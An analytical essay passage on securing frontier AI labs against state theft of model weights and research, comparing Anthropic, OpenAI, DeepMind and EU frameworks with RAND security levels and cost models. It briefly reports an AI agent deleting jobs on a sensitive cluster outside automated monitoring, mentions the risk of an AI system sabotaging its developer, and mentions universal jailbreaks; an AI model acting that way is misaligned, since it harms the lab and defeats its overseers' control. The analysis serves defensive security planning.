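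The tests are getting less reliable, though. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had passed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms.

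A bigger weakness is that a state could steal methods from a lab whose models are harmless and use them to build a dangerous model of its own. The formula handles this well enough if the harm includes what the thief does later, but the security thresholds in Anthropic's policy are almost entirely about model weights.

### From a finding to a list of attackers

Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1, shows how finding that a model has a dangerous capability leads to security requirements. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. Anthropic then considers how that help might lead to a catastrophe, which thieves could use a stolen model to cause it, and which controls would stop them. It calls the resulting protections ASL-3 and first activated them on 22 May 2025.

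According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), ASL-3 aims to keep weights highly protected against most attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. One control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes it harder to copy several terabytes of weights unnoticed. Another requires a second employee to approve access to the weights.

Anthropic explicitly leaves out three groups:

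- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws
- sophisticated insiders, which includes anyone with lasting access to the systems that process weights

Another appendix of the report defines the scope differently, excluding state attackers with abilities such as building new chains of attacks on unknown flaws. A state group with cruder tools could therefore be in scope. The 2024 phishing emails to OpenAI's staff were precisely targeted but technically crude. If a state was behind them, a similar campaign against Anthropic would be out of scope under the other wording but arguably in scope under this one.

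Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded group as a security incident. Excluding a group means only that the company does not claim ASL-3 would stop it.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 security was not required to stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway, so excluding them made little difference to the risk. The danger from automated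 research was mainly that an AI system might sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, although the timing makes it reasonable to suspect that Anthropic lowered the standard so that it could meet it. A state that steals a model for its own engineers will probably not share it with thousands of amateurs. For the same reason, a policy built around those amateurs offers little protection against the state.

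The policy also puts more weight on jailbreaks than on spies, and Anthropic has prioritized its work accordingly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. One purpose was to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams trying to get past its safeguards.

ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals but not state groups, and that distinction may not last. Anthropic (2026) found that AI has largely removed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. If so, criminals will increasingly attack the way state groups do.

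In October 2024, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to guard its less capable models against distillation, reasoning that these models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. It may have been right that the public was in no danger, but according to the American agencies, its Chinese competitors started copying at about the same time.

### What the 2026 policy requires

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

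| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| CB-2: stands in for scarce experts in developing new weapons, with potential harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
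| Automated research: replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or helps to double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research projects; logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |

Anthropic doesn't promise SL4 at any capability threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy committed the company to protecting against state-level theft, and implied that it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the implied pause because it feared falling behind less careful rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and said that SL5 was not currently possible.

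One exception applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model at the automated-research threshold. It would then delay development until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

The recommendations would require a lab to strengthen its security once a model crosses a capability threshold. The lab would then match its level of security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. A lab that took the argument for early hardening seriously would also base the timing on its likely attackers.

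### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High rating requires security controls, including access limits and checks on suppliers. OpenAI said it would halt development at a Critical rating until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't tie either rating to a RAND security level or a class of attacker, so readers can't tell whether the High controls are meant to stop a foreign intelligence service.

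The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly at SL2 for models that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. SL2 is meant to stop professional opportunists, so a state intelligence service could probably get past it. A state that wanted a model for its own weapons programme would face stronger security only if the model could also greatly accelerate AI research.

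In July 2025, the European Union published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI law. The Code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and the developer must consider its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer that expects spies therefore has to include them, even if its models are not yet dangerous. Of these four frameworks, the Code comes closest to a rule based on attacker interest, although the developer decides which attackers it expects.

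The Code exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. This fits the view that stealing a model does little harm when a better one is free. The exemption also expands each time a developer publishes a stronger open model.

### The two sets of dates

Declared thresholds are the best public record of when labs thought their models might be dangerous, and their dates can be compared with those of known attempts to steal the labs' secrets.

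| Date | Targeting | Declared threshold or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Linwei Ding begins copying Google's files | |
| May 2024 | A suspected China-based group emails OpenAI's staff | |
| By late 2024 | Chinese companies begin distilling American models, according to American agencies | |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution |
| July 2025 | | OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution |
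| February 2026 | | OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High in cyber |
| 1 September 2026 | | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber |
| September 2026 | Google's report of a Chinese state group stealing AI research from North American institutions reaches the press | |
| 22 September 2026 | | Anthropic finds that Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 |

Which came first depends on what counts as state targeting. A loose definition includes any taking of a lab's secrets or capabilities for a foreign company's benefit, even if no state was involved. A middle definition requires an attempt on a frontier lab by a group with suspected state links. A strict definition requires a serious operation against a frontier lab, at OC4 or above, that someone has credibly attributed to a state.

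| Definition | Earliest known case | Months before High in biology | Months before High in cyber | Months before Critical in cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Ding, May 2022 | 38 | 45 | 52 |
| Middle | Emails to OpenAI, May 2024 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Strict | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Measured from Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 instead of OpenAI's biology rating, the first gap would be two months shorter, at 36 months under the loose definition and 12 months under the middle one.

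Under the loose definition, interest clearly came first, but much of it did not come from states. Ding seems to have wanted to get rich, and the 38-month gap in his case is between a theft from one company, Google, and a threshold at another, OpenAI. If only the distillation campaigns count, and they are dated from December 2024, the gap before the biology rating shrinks to seven months. Those accused of running the campaigns are also companies rather than states.

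It also holds under the middle definition, and here both dates come from the same lab. OpenAI received the emails 14 months before it first rated a model High. But this result depends on one cheap email campaign, and nobody has established that it was linked to the Chinese government. If the senders were ordinary criminals, there is no other early case that meets the middle definition.

Under the strict definition, the claim is unproven. A broader definition that covered research institutions as well as labs would include the group that Google attributes to the Chinese state. Press reports in September 2026 said the group had kept access to some networks for more than a year, so it was inside at least one by about September 2025, two months after the biology rating and five months before the first cyber rating. It may have broken in earlier, and it may not have started looking for AI research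 until later.

The declared dates may also be wrong in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic first acted as a precaution, so their models may have become dangerous later than the table suggests, which would lengthen the gaps. But a lab may also delay declaring that a model has reached a threshold if doing so would force it to spend heavily or stop work. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting its policy. Such a delay would make the gaps look longer than they were. Undiscovered espionage would make them look shorter, because states' interest would have begun earlier than recorded.

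The public learned of the emails in October 2024, nine months before the biology rating, so even a lab that accepted the middle definition would have had little time to prepare. If hardening takes years, a lab that waits for a documented state attempt will also be late. The case for starting early therefore has to rely on forecasts of state interest, just as the opposing view relies on forecasts of capability.

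The order of the dates also does not show that spies' interest in a lab is unrelated to the danger of its models. A spy who wrote to OpenAI's staff in 2024 might have been after the models OpenAI would have in 2026. In that case, a lab could have foreseen the attack by forecasting its own models' abilities, without separately assessing what spies wanted.

### Cyber capability and the shrinking gap

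By late 2026 the labs had declared that their models had reached several of the thresholds their policies had treated as future events. In cyber, attackers may have started targeting labs years before OpenAI's Critical rating, but a lab deciding what to do now can no longer count on several years in which a stolen model would do little harm. By OpenAI's own assessment, a stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra could open new routes to severe harm. The model should therefore already have strong protection, whether security is scheduled by potential harm or by attacker interest.

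They may still disagree about other labs, because the policies do not cover the same dangers. Anthropic's current table has no threshold for cyberattacks, and so no danger date for them. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations in the February rewrite, and Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have thought such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Hacking skills equal to Astra's would trigger Critical safeguards at OpenAI, where the danger date for cyber has already passed, but would not by themselves trigger any new security requirement at Anthropic.

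In biology, Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1, for which Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, but not CB-2, for which it recommends SL4. Someone who trusts these thresholds would worry about theft by criminals for now, but someone who thinks a foreign intelligence service already wants the model, for whatever reason, would want SL4 today.

Anthropic's recent security decisions go beyond what its thresholds require. Mathur reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It also plans to move more of its research into similar environments, to protect its algorithmic secrets as well as its model weights. The company was strengthening its defences before its next model existed, and Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted that model's delay.

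## How long hardening takes and where the labs stand

Premise 3 is that hardening a lab against a serious state effort takes years. How long it takes depends on the level of security the lab needs and how much of it the lab already has. A lab can put many SL3 measures in place within months, but defences against intelligence services also depend on buildings, chips and suppliers.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

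At SL3, a lab protects its weights mostly with software and rules. It stores them in a few central places and requires more than one person to approve sensitive access. Researchers run the model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. RAND's SL3 measures also include two independent layers of security and an insider-threat programme, which looks for employees who might steal or leak.

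At SL4, the lab can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else does. A limit on outgoing data is useless if the attacker controls the computer that enforces it, so the lab has to build the limit into hardware. RAND also raises the number of independent security layers to four and calls for the lab to vet its investors and occasionally test its employees' integrity.

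A lab at SL5 keeps its weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised. The lab makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it has eight layers of security.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It had left out measures that needed novel research, so the obstacle was mostly equipment that still had to be developed. RAND also said that some of the work for the higher levels "may require years", but did not specify how many in its conclusion.

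A lab cannot make up for one missing security measure by spending more on another, because better software does not stop someone from bribing an engineer. RAND listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) and judged that eight were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 operations. A lab therefore reaches a security level only when it has finished the slowest measure that level requires.

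### Quick, medium and slow measures

The durations in this table are rough estimates, not RAND's own.

| Lead time | Measures | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Days to months | Fewer people with access; approval by a second person; restricted interfaces; blocking unapproved internet traffic | Management decisions and engineers' time |
| Several months to two years | Insider-threat programme; staff vetting; supplier controls | Recruitment, contracts and employment law |
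| Years | Security built into chips; shielded and isolated facilities; trusted hardware suppliers | Chip design, construction and manufacturing |

OpenAI's tightening of security shows how fast a lab can put the quicker measures in place. From summer 2024 it restricted who could learn about new algorithms. Staff working on its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. According to Babel's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report, by July 2025 OpenAI also kept much of its technology on disconnected systems, required fingerprint checks for some rooms and blocked any internet connection it had not specifically approved.

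OpenAI's security hardening took about a year. DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, and OpenAI accused it of building the model through distillation. OpenAI then sped up its security work because of this suspected copying, not because it had found that its own models had become dangerous.

Quick measures can still be controversial. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A lab could change the permissions in a day, but its researchers might need months to learn to work without access.

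The medium measures depend more on people outside the lab. A lab that wants its suppliers to meet stricter rules has to negotiate new contracts, and the suppliers have to do the same with their subcontractors. Vetting takes time because investigators have to interview referees, and the law limits what a private company may ask.

### Why a lab cannot buy the slow measures late

A chip's security features have to be in its design before the manufacturer finalises it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) advises labs to approach chipmakers while they are still planning a chip, because such features take years to develop. It also notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on protections in a separate processor to isolate their memory, and that makers of commercial chips do not claim to stop physical attacks. A lab that discovers these weaknesses after buying a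 hundred thousand chips has to accept them or replace the chips.

Labs may not have to depend on the chipmakers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a lab could allow only a small set of programs that it has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This would be harder to engineer but would not need a new chip.

Buildings have a similar problem, because shielding that stops a computer's radio emissions from leaking out is best built into the walls from the start. TIME's *Exclusive Report* quoted Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security, who warned in April 2025 that dozens of data centre sites could be impossible to retrofit. He and his co-author also found that many critical data centre parts come mostly or only from China, and that many have waiting lists of several years. A lab that insists on trusted suppliers would have fewer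 places to order from.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, contrasted the years it takes to build secure facilities and supply chains with the months it takes models to improve. Gladstone sells security advice and Arnold was arguing for stronger government action, so neither is a neutral judge of urgency. But the point about chips and buildings doesn't depend on their judgement, since a finished chip is clearly hard to redesign.

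When a lab works on several measures at once, the total time depends on the longest sequence:

lead time of a level = length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another

Suppose new chips take three years to design and make and another six months to install and test, a shielded building takes two years, and vetting the staff takes one. If the lab starts all three at once, its lead time is three and a half years. Vetting staff faster or finishing the building early would not shorten the lead time, because the chips would still take three and a half years.

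In an emergency, a lab could disconnect its best model and lock the weights in a safe within hours, which would keep out most thieves. But the lab could not sell the model or use it for research while the weights were locked away, so it would be very hard to keep this up against a state that can wait. Premise 3 is therefore about a lab that intends to keep working.

### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed attempt so far to turn RAND's highest security level into instructions. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs. The group thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for their contributions, but neither necessarily endorses the draft.

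The draft, dated March 2026, covers only the measures with long lead times. A lab following it would keep its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each housed in a single building and isolated within a network that is itself cut off from the internet. Engineers would have to test and cryptographically sign all code before running it in an enclave, and could not write code interactively there. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from sending the weights out even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers would require encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

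The rooms would follow American rules for handling secret intelligence. Their walls, floors and ceilings would be solid, with no gaps. They would contain no wireless devices and have windows only where safety codes required them. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues say that labs must start now to keep SL5 possible by "2028/2029". Counted from March 2026, that leaves between 22 months (to the start of 2028) and 45 months (to the end of 2029). This is the best public figure for SL5's lead time, but it comes from the group's target, not from the experience of anyone who has built such a facility.

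The group also wants advance preparation to let a lab switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The lab would pay for the buildings and chips early but impose the most burdensome rules on researchers only when necessary.

Some parts of hardening have no known lead time. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, or whether it would need the government's help and perhaps a new law. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether a lab can secure long-distance links between its sites, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. A lab can allow for a building's lead time by starting early, but it can't be sure that a research breakthrough will come by 2028.

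### Secure data centres for finished models

RAND has since become more optimistic about one part of SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for facilities that run trained models and protect them against the most advanced states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and includes data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

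RAND says such a centre can be built today with proven technologies. This weakens its 2024 judgement that SL5 was impossible, but only for centres of this kind. They would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A defence ministry could work within these limits, but a lab whose researchers change their code every day could not do its main work there.

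RAND next recommends detailed design and prototyping. A lab that wanted one of these centres would therefore still need to design, build and test it, even if it did not have to wait for new technology.

### Insights need different protection

RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, lists 44 attack vectors and sets out five levels of security for insights. The security measures overlap with those for weights, but the difference in size between insights and weights matters a great deal.

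If a lab limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day (an invented figure), a thief who used the whole allowance would need 500 days to copy the weights of a five-terabyte model. By then, open models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. At the same rate, a one-megabyte document describing a new training method would get out in about nine seconds.

An engineer can also remember a method and take it elsewhere, and many more people need to know a lab's methods than need to copy its weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore say that the choice of building rules depends partly on whether a lab is protecting only weights and encryption keys or also its algorithms. The slow hardware measures help most in protecting weights. To protect methods, a lab has to rely more on vetting people and restricting what each of them knows, which it can at least begin sooner.

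This matters for timing because a state with its own AI developers may most want a lab's insights, even when the lab's models are harmless. A lab that started with compartments and vetting could reduce the risk of their theft years before it had a shielded data centre. But compartments tend to slow progress, because they keep researchers from discussing their work with colleagues.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

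The most recent public estimate of the labs' security puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It comes from an unverified Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, carried by Daily Sabah, that relied on two unnamed sources.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has looked into security at both companies, made a similar claim on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". To withstand a highly capable state, Rosen said, they would need isolated systems, tighter control of their supply chains and fewer employees with access. These changes could slow model development. She also thought the companies would need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government.

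Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to".

Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required companies and governments to keep working together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some using AI, according to *OpenAI και Anthropic* on the Greek news site Newsit. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

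The rating also fits what Anthropic says about itself. Its ASL-3 protections have a similar name to RAND's SL3 but are less strict, because they exclude sophisticated insiders and SL3 covers insiders. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall just short of SL3.

### What Anthropic conceded in August

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, repeats that the company's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that attack with chains of previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer currently meets that standard, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document on ai.rud.is.

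Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the job to get harder. It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. It expects AI to improve attackers' skills faster than defences mature. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as labs close off distillation and other ways to use their models without restrictions. Attackers' interest could grow for this reason even if no model becomes more dangerous. If Anthropic is right, a lab that doesn't improve its security will get further from being ready.

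Anthropic listed ten security controls, including one that requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. It redacted caveats about six of the controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work in practice. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have asked for an external review of Anthropic's report but did not.

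The report also disclosed a breach through suppliers. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026. The company contained the breach within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data.

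The contractors could send questions to Mythos Preview and collect the answers, but could not copy the model. Such access would still interest a state, because Anthropic had not opened Mythos Preview to the public. No public evidence links these contractors to a government. But about 50,000 people had done feedback work for Anthropic through contracting companies over the previous year, and ai.rud.is reports that only those companies had vetted them. An intelligence service would surely find it easier to place someone in that group than among the employees who can approve access to the weights.

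Closing the hole took hours, but better vetting of 50,000 contractors would take much longer, and without the tip Anthropic might not have found the hole when it did. The lead time for a security measure lasts until the measure works, and two other incidents show that a lab can be wrong about when it starts working. In one, a setting switched off the filters meant to stop the same contractors from getting help with biological weapons. Nobody noticed for eleven months because the setting also switched off the log that would have shown what the filters caught.

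In the other incident, an AI agent deleted many jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who had started it, so the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. A spy who only read files there might have left even less evidence.

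### Experts who doubt the higher levels

If the RAND experts who thought SL3 would stop every attacker are right, premise 3 is mostly wrong, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have only quick and medium-length work left and could probably finish it within a year or two.

Past attacks make this hard to believe. RAND points to severe breaches of organisations that had invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme. But the optimists may be partly right, because a state with many targets might not bother with a lab that is merely difficult to attack.

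Other experts claimed that no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, a lab will always be exposed to a state's top-priority operations, however early it starts hardening, and would do better to spend its money on detecting intruders sooner or on keeping less worth stealing. Someone who believes this could accept that hardening takes years and still reject the conclusion that a lab should start early on SL5.

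SL4 is easier to defend because the attacks it is meant to stop are much more common. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and repeated attempts add up:

chance that at least one attempt succeeds = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^number of attempts

If each OC4 operation has a 10% chance of success and a lab faces five of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If SL4 protections cut the chance per attempt to 2%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and the attempts would not be independent, since a state learns from each failure. But a lab could get most of this benefit even if the pessimists are right about OC5. Some SL4 protections, such as hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, may require a lab to change how it sets up its data centres.

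## Setting the schedule by attacker interest

If the four premises hold, a lab should count back from the date when a foreign intelligence service starts a serious effort against it, not from the date when its models become dangerous. Either way, it has to allow for the lead time:

danger-based start = forecast danger date − lead time

interest-based start = interest date − lead time (or today, if that date has passed)

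Under premise 2, the interest date has already passed, so the interest-based schedule starts today. The lab will still be exposed for one full lead time. On the danger-based schedule, it will be exposed until the forecast danger date, or for one lead time if that is longer.

The two schedules differ only when the danger date is further away than the lead time. A lab that expects dangerous models in two years and needs two years to construct a shielded building has to start today on either schedule. The schedules differ mainly on measures that a lab could put in place quickly, which a lab on the danger-based schedule would leave until shortly before the danger date.

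### A worked example

The expected loss from theft adds up the risk in each month:

expected loss = sum over all months of (chance of theft in the month × loss if a theft happens then)

This example uses invented numbers. Spies are already trying to get into a lab that expects its models to become dangerous in 48 months. The lab is considering protections that take 24 months to put in place. The chance of a theft is 1% a month without the protections and 0.2% with them. A theft would cost $2 billion before the models become dangerous and $100 billion after. The protections cost $10 million a month to run, mostly because they slow research. The table covers five years.

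| | Interest-based schedule | Danger-based schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts | Today | After 24 months |
| Protections ready | After 24 months | After 48 months |
| Expected theft loss before the danger date | $576 million | $960 million |
| Expected theft loss in the year after it | $2,400 million | $2,400 million |
| Running cost of the protections | $360 million | $120 million |
| Total | $3,336 million | $3,480 million |

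Starting today saves $144 million. The whole difference comes from months 25 to 48, when only the lab that started today has the protections. In those two years it avoids $384 million of expected theft loss and pays $240 million in running costs. The table excludes construction costs, which the lab pays on either schedule. However, paying them two years sooner has its own cost, and equipment bought early may turn out to be the wrong kind.

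### The break-even point

An early month of protection is worth paying for if it prevents more expected loss than it costs:

break-even early loss = monthly cost of the protections ÷ reduction in the monthly chance of theft

In the example this is $10 million ÷ 0.8%, or $1.25 billion. If a theft before the danger date would cost less than that, the danger-based schedule is better. The formula omits the lead time and the danger date because they affect only the number of early months, not whether each one is worth the money.

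The early loss should include any later losses the theft leads to. If one early break-in in 50 leaves an intruder inside who goes on to steal the dangerous model, that adds 2% of $100 billion to the early loss, and this $2 billion is above the break-even point by itself. So an early theft that seems to do little damage can still justify early protection, unless the lab is confident it would find the intruder before the dangerous model is stolen.

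The break-even point also varies widely between measures. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights might cost $1 million a month and cut the monthly chance of theft by 0.4 percentage points, so it would pay for itself if an early theft cost more than $250 million. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, or about $333 million a month for a lab that spends $1 billion. Even if SL5 cut the monthly chance of theft by 0.8 percentage points, an early theft would have to cost about $42 billion to justify it. A lab could reasonably adopt the approval rule today and put off full SL5, even if it were sure that spies were already trying to steal its weights.

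The example assumes a serious espionage effort. A lab that doubts this can multiply the benefit of early protection by the probability that the effort is real. Early protection is then worthwhile if that probability is above 62.5% for an early loss of $2 billion, or above 25% for an early loss of $5 billion. The illustrative reading of the public record given earlier raised a reader's probability from 50% to 69%, which is slightly above the 62.5% threshold.

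### When the danger forecast is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that the lab knows exactly when its models will become dangerous. In practice it has only a forecast, and the consequences of an error depend heavily on its direction. If the models become dangerous a year later than forecast, a lab on the danger-based schedule has paid for a year of protection it did not yet need. A lab whose models become dangerous a year early spends that year with a dangerous model and weak security, and a long lead time prevents it from catching up.

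An early loss of $1 billion is below the break-even point, so a lab facing that loss would find the danger-based schedule $48 million cheaper if its forecast were perfect. The next table shows how high the chance of danger arriving a year early would have to be to cancel this saving.

| Loss from a theft after the danger date | Chance of danger arriving a year early that makes starting today better |
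|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% |
| $5 billion | 12.5% |
| $20 billion | 2.6% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% |

Few forecasters would claim to be 99.5% sure that dangerous capability won't arrive a year earlier than forecast. If a theft could do $100 billion of harm, that uncertainty is a better reason to start early than anything known about spies. The lower losses may be more realistic for theft by a state, which would probably keep the model to itself.

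Someone who prefers the danger-based schedule can accept all this and add a safety margin:

danger-based start = forecast danger date − lead time − margin

With a margin of 24 months, the lab in the example would start today. In practice, the two sides may disagree mainly about how large the margin should be.

### Signs that justify a higher level

Attackers' level of interest varies, so a single trigger for all of a lab's security measures would be too crude. The following signs would help a lab tell whether it faces routine state operations, which call for SL4, or a top-priority operation, which calls for SL5.

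| Move | Sign | Who would probably see it first |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 to SL4 | The same state-linked group makes repeated attempts on the lab's systems or its staff's personal accounts | The lab; email security companies |
| SL3 to SL4 | A state group steals AI research from the lab's suppliers, partners or similar institutions | Threat-intelligence companies |
| SL3 to SL4 | A leading intelligence service adds AI labs to its regular targets | Governments |
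| SL3 to SL4 | Chip controls or safeguards against distillation close off a cheaper way to get the same capability | Anyone who follows the news |
| SL4 to SL5 | An attacker uses a series of unknown software flaws, or altered hardware, prepared for this lab's systems | The lab and its suppliers; governments |
| SL4 to SL5 | A foreign service recruits or plants someone with access to the weights | Counterintelligence agencies; the lab's insider-threat team |
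| SL4 to SL5 | A top service moves some of its best teams to AI labs | Governments only |
| SL4 to SL5 | The lab discovers that it holds something of exceptional value to a state, such as a code-breaking method | The lab |

Some of these signs have arguably appeared already. Google says a Chinese state group stole AI research from North American institutions, and both chip controls and safeguards against distillation became stricter in 2026. These are reasonable grounds for a leading American lab to start on SL4 now. The evidence for SL5 is thinner, because although the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found would count, no other SL5 sign is public. The two companies could give those findings the strictest protection available without imposing SL5 rules on everyone who trains a chatbot.

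A single sign of attacker interest is often ambiguous. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in early October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he hid a customised audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room and photographed another room used for sensitive meetings. Mint reports no allegation of foreign government involvement. If the allegations are true, they are a good reason to search meeting rooms regularly for hidden devices, which RAND already expects at SL3, but they would not justify a move to SL5. A lab could reasonably wait for two signs from independent sources before imposing its most expensive rules, unless a government with good access told it that a major operation was under way.

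Attackers can also exploit a trigger they know about. A rival state might stage a few noisy attacks to make a lab restrict its own researchers, or it might operate quietly enough to avoid setting off the trigger. Labs therefore have some reason to publish the general policy but keep the specific signs that activate it confidential. They could also let the most burdensome rules lapse after a year unless someone makes the case for renewing them.

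### Getting the signs to the people who decide

A lab's security team can see the attacks on its own network but usually knows little about the attacker's priorities. Governments may know those priorities but classify much of what they know. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study based partly on 17 interviews, suggests that the American government should give labs high-level assessments of whether, and how heavily, states are targeting frontier models. One industry interviewee said that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can get for themselves, and too little information that would help executives decide how much to invest.

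The government can share secret assessments in two ways. The first is to give security clearances to some of a lab's staff, who could then read the intelligence but not repeat most of it to their colleagues. They would also need access to secure rooms, which newer labs may not have. The second is to write "tearlines", short unclassified versions that leave out how the government got the information. A tearline might be enough to warn a lab about a hacking campaign, but an executive who has to approve a year of slower research may want to see more of the evidence.

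Mitch and colleagues warn that more sharing does not always help, because a security team with more reports than it can read may miss the important one. They recommend that a single agency deal with the labs, and that the labs begin the dialogue by explaining what they need to know.

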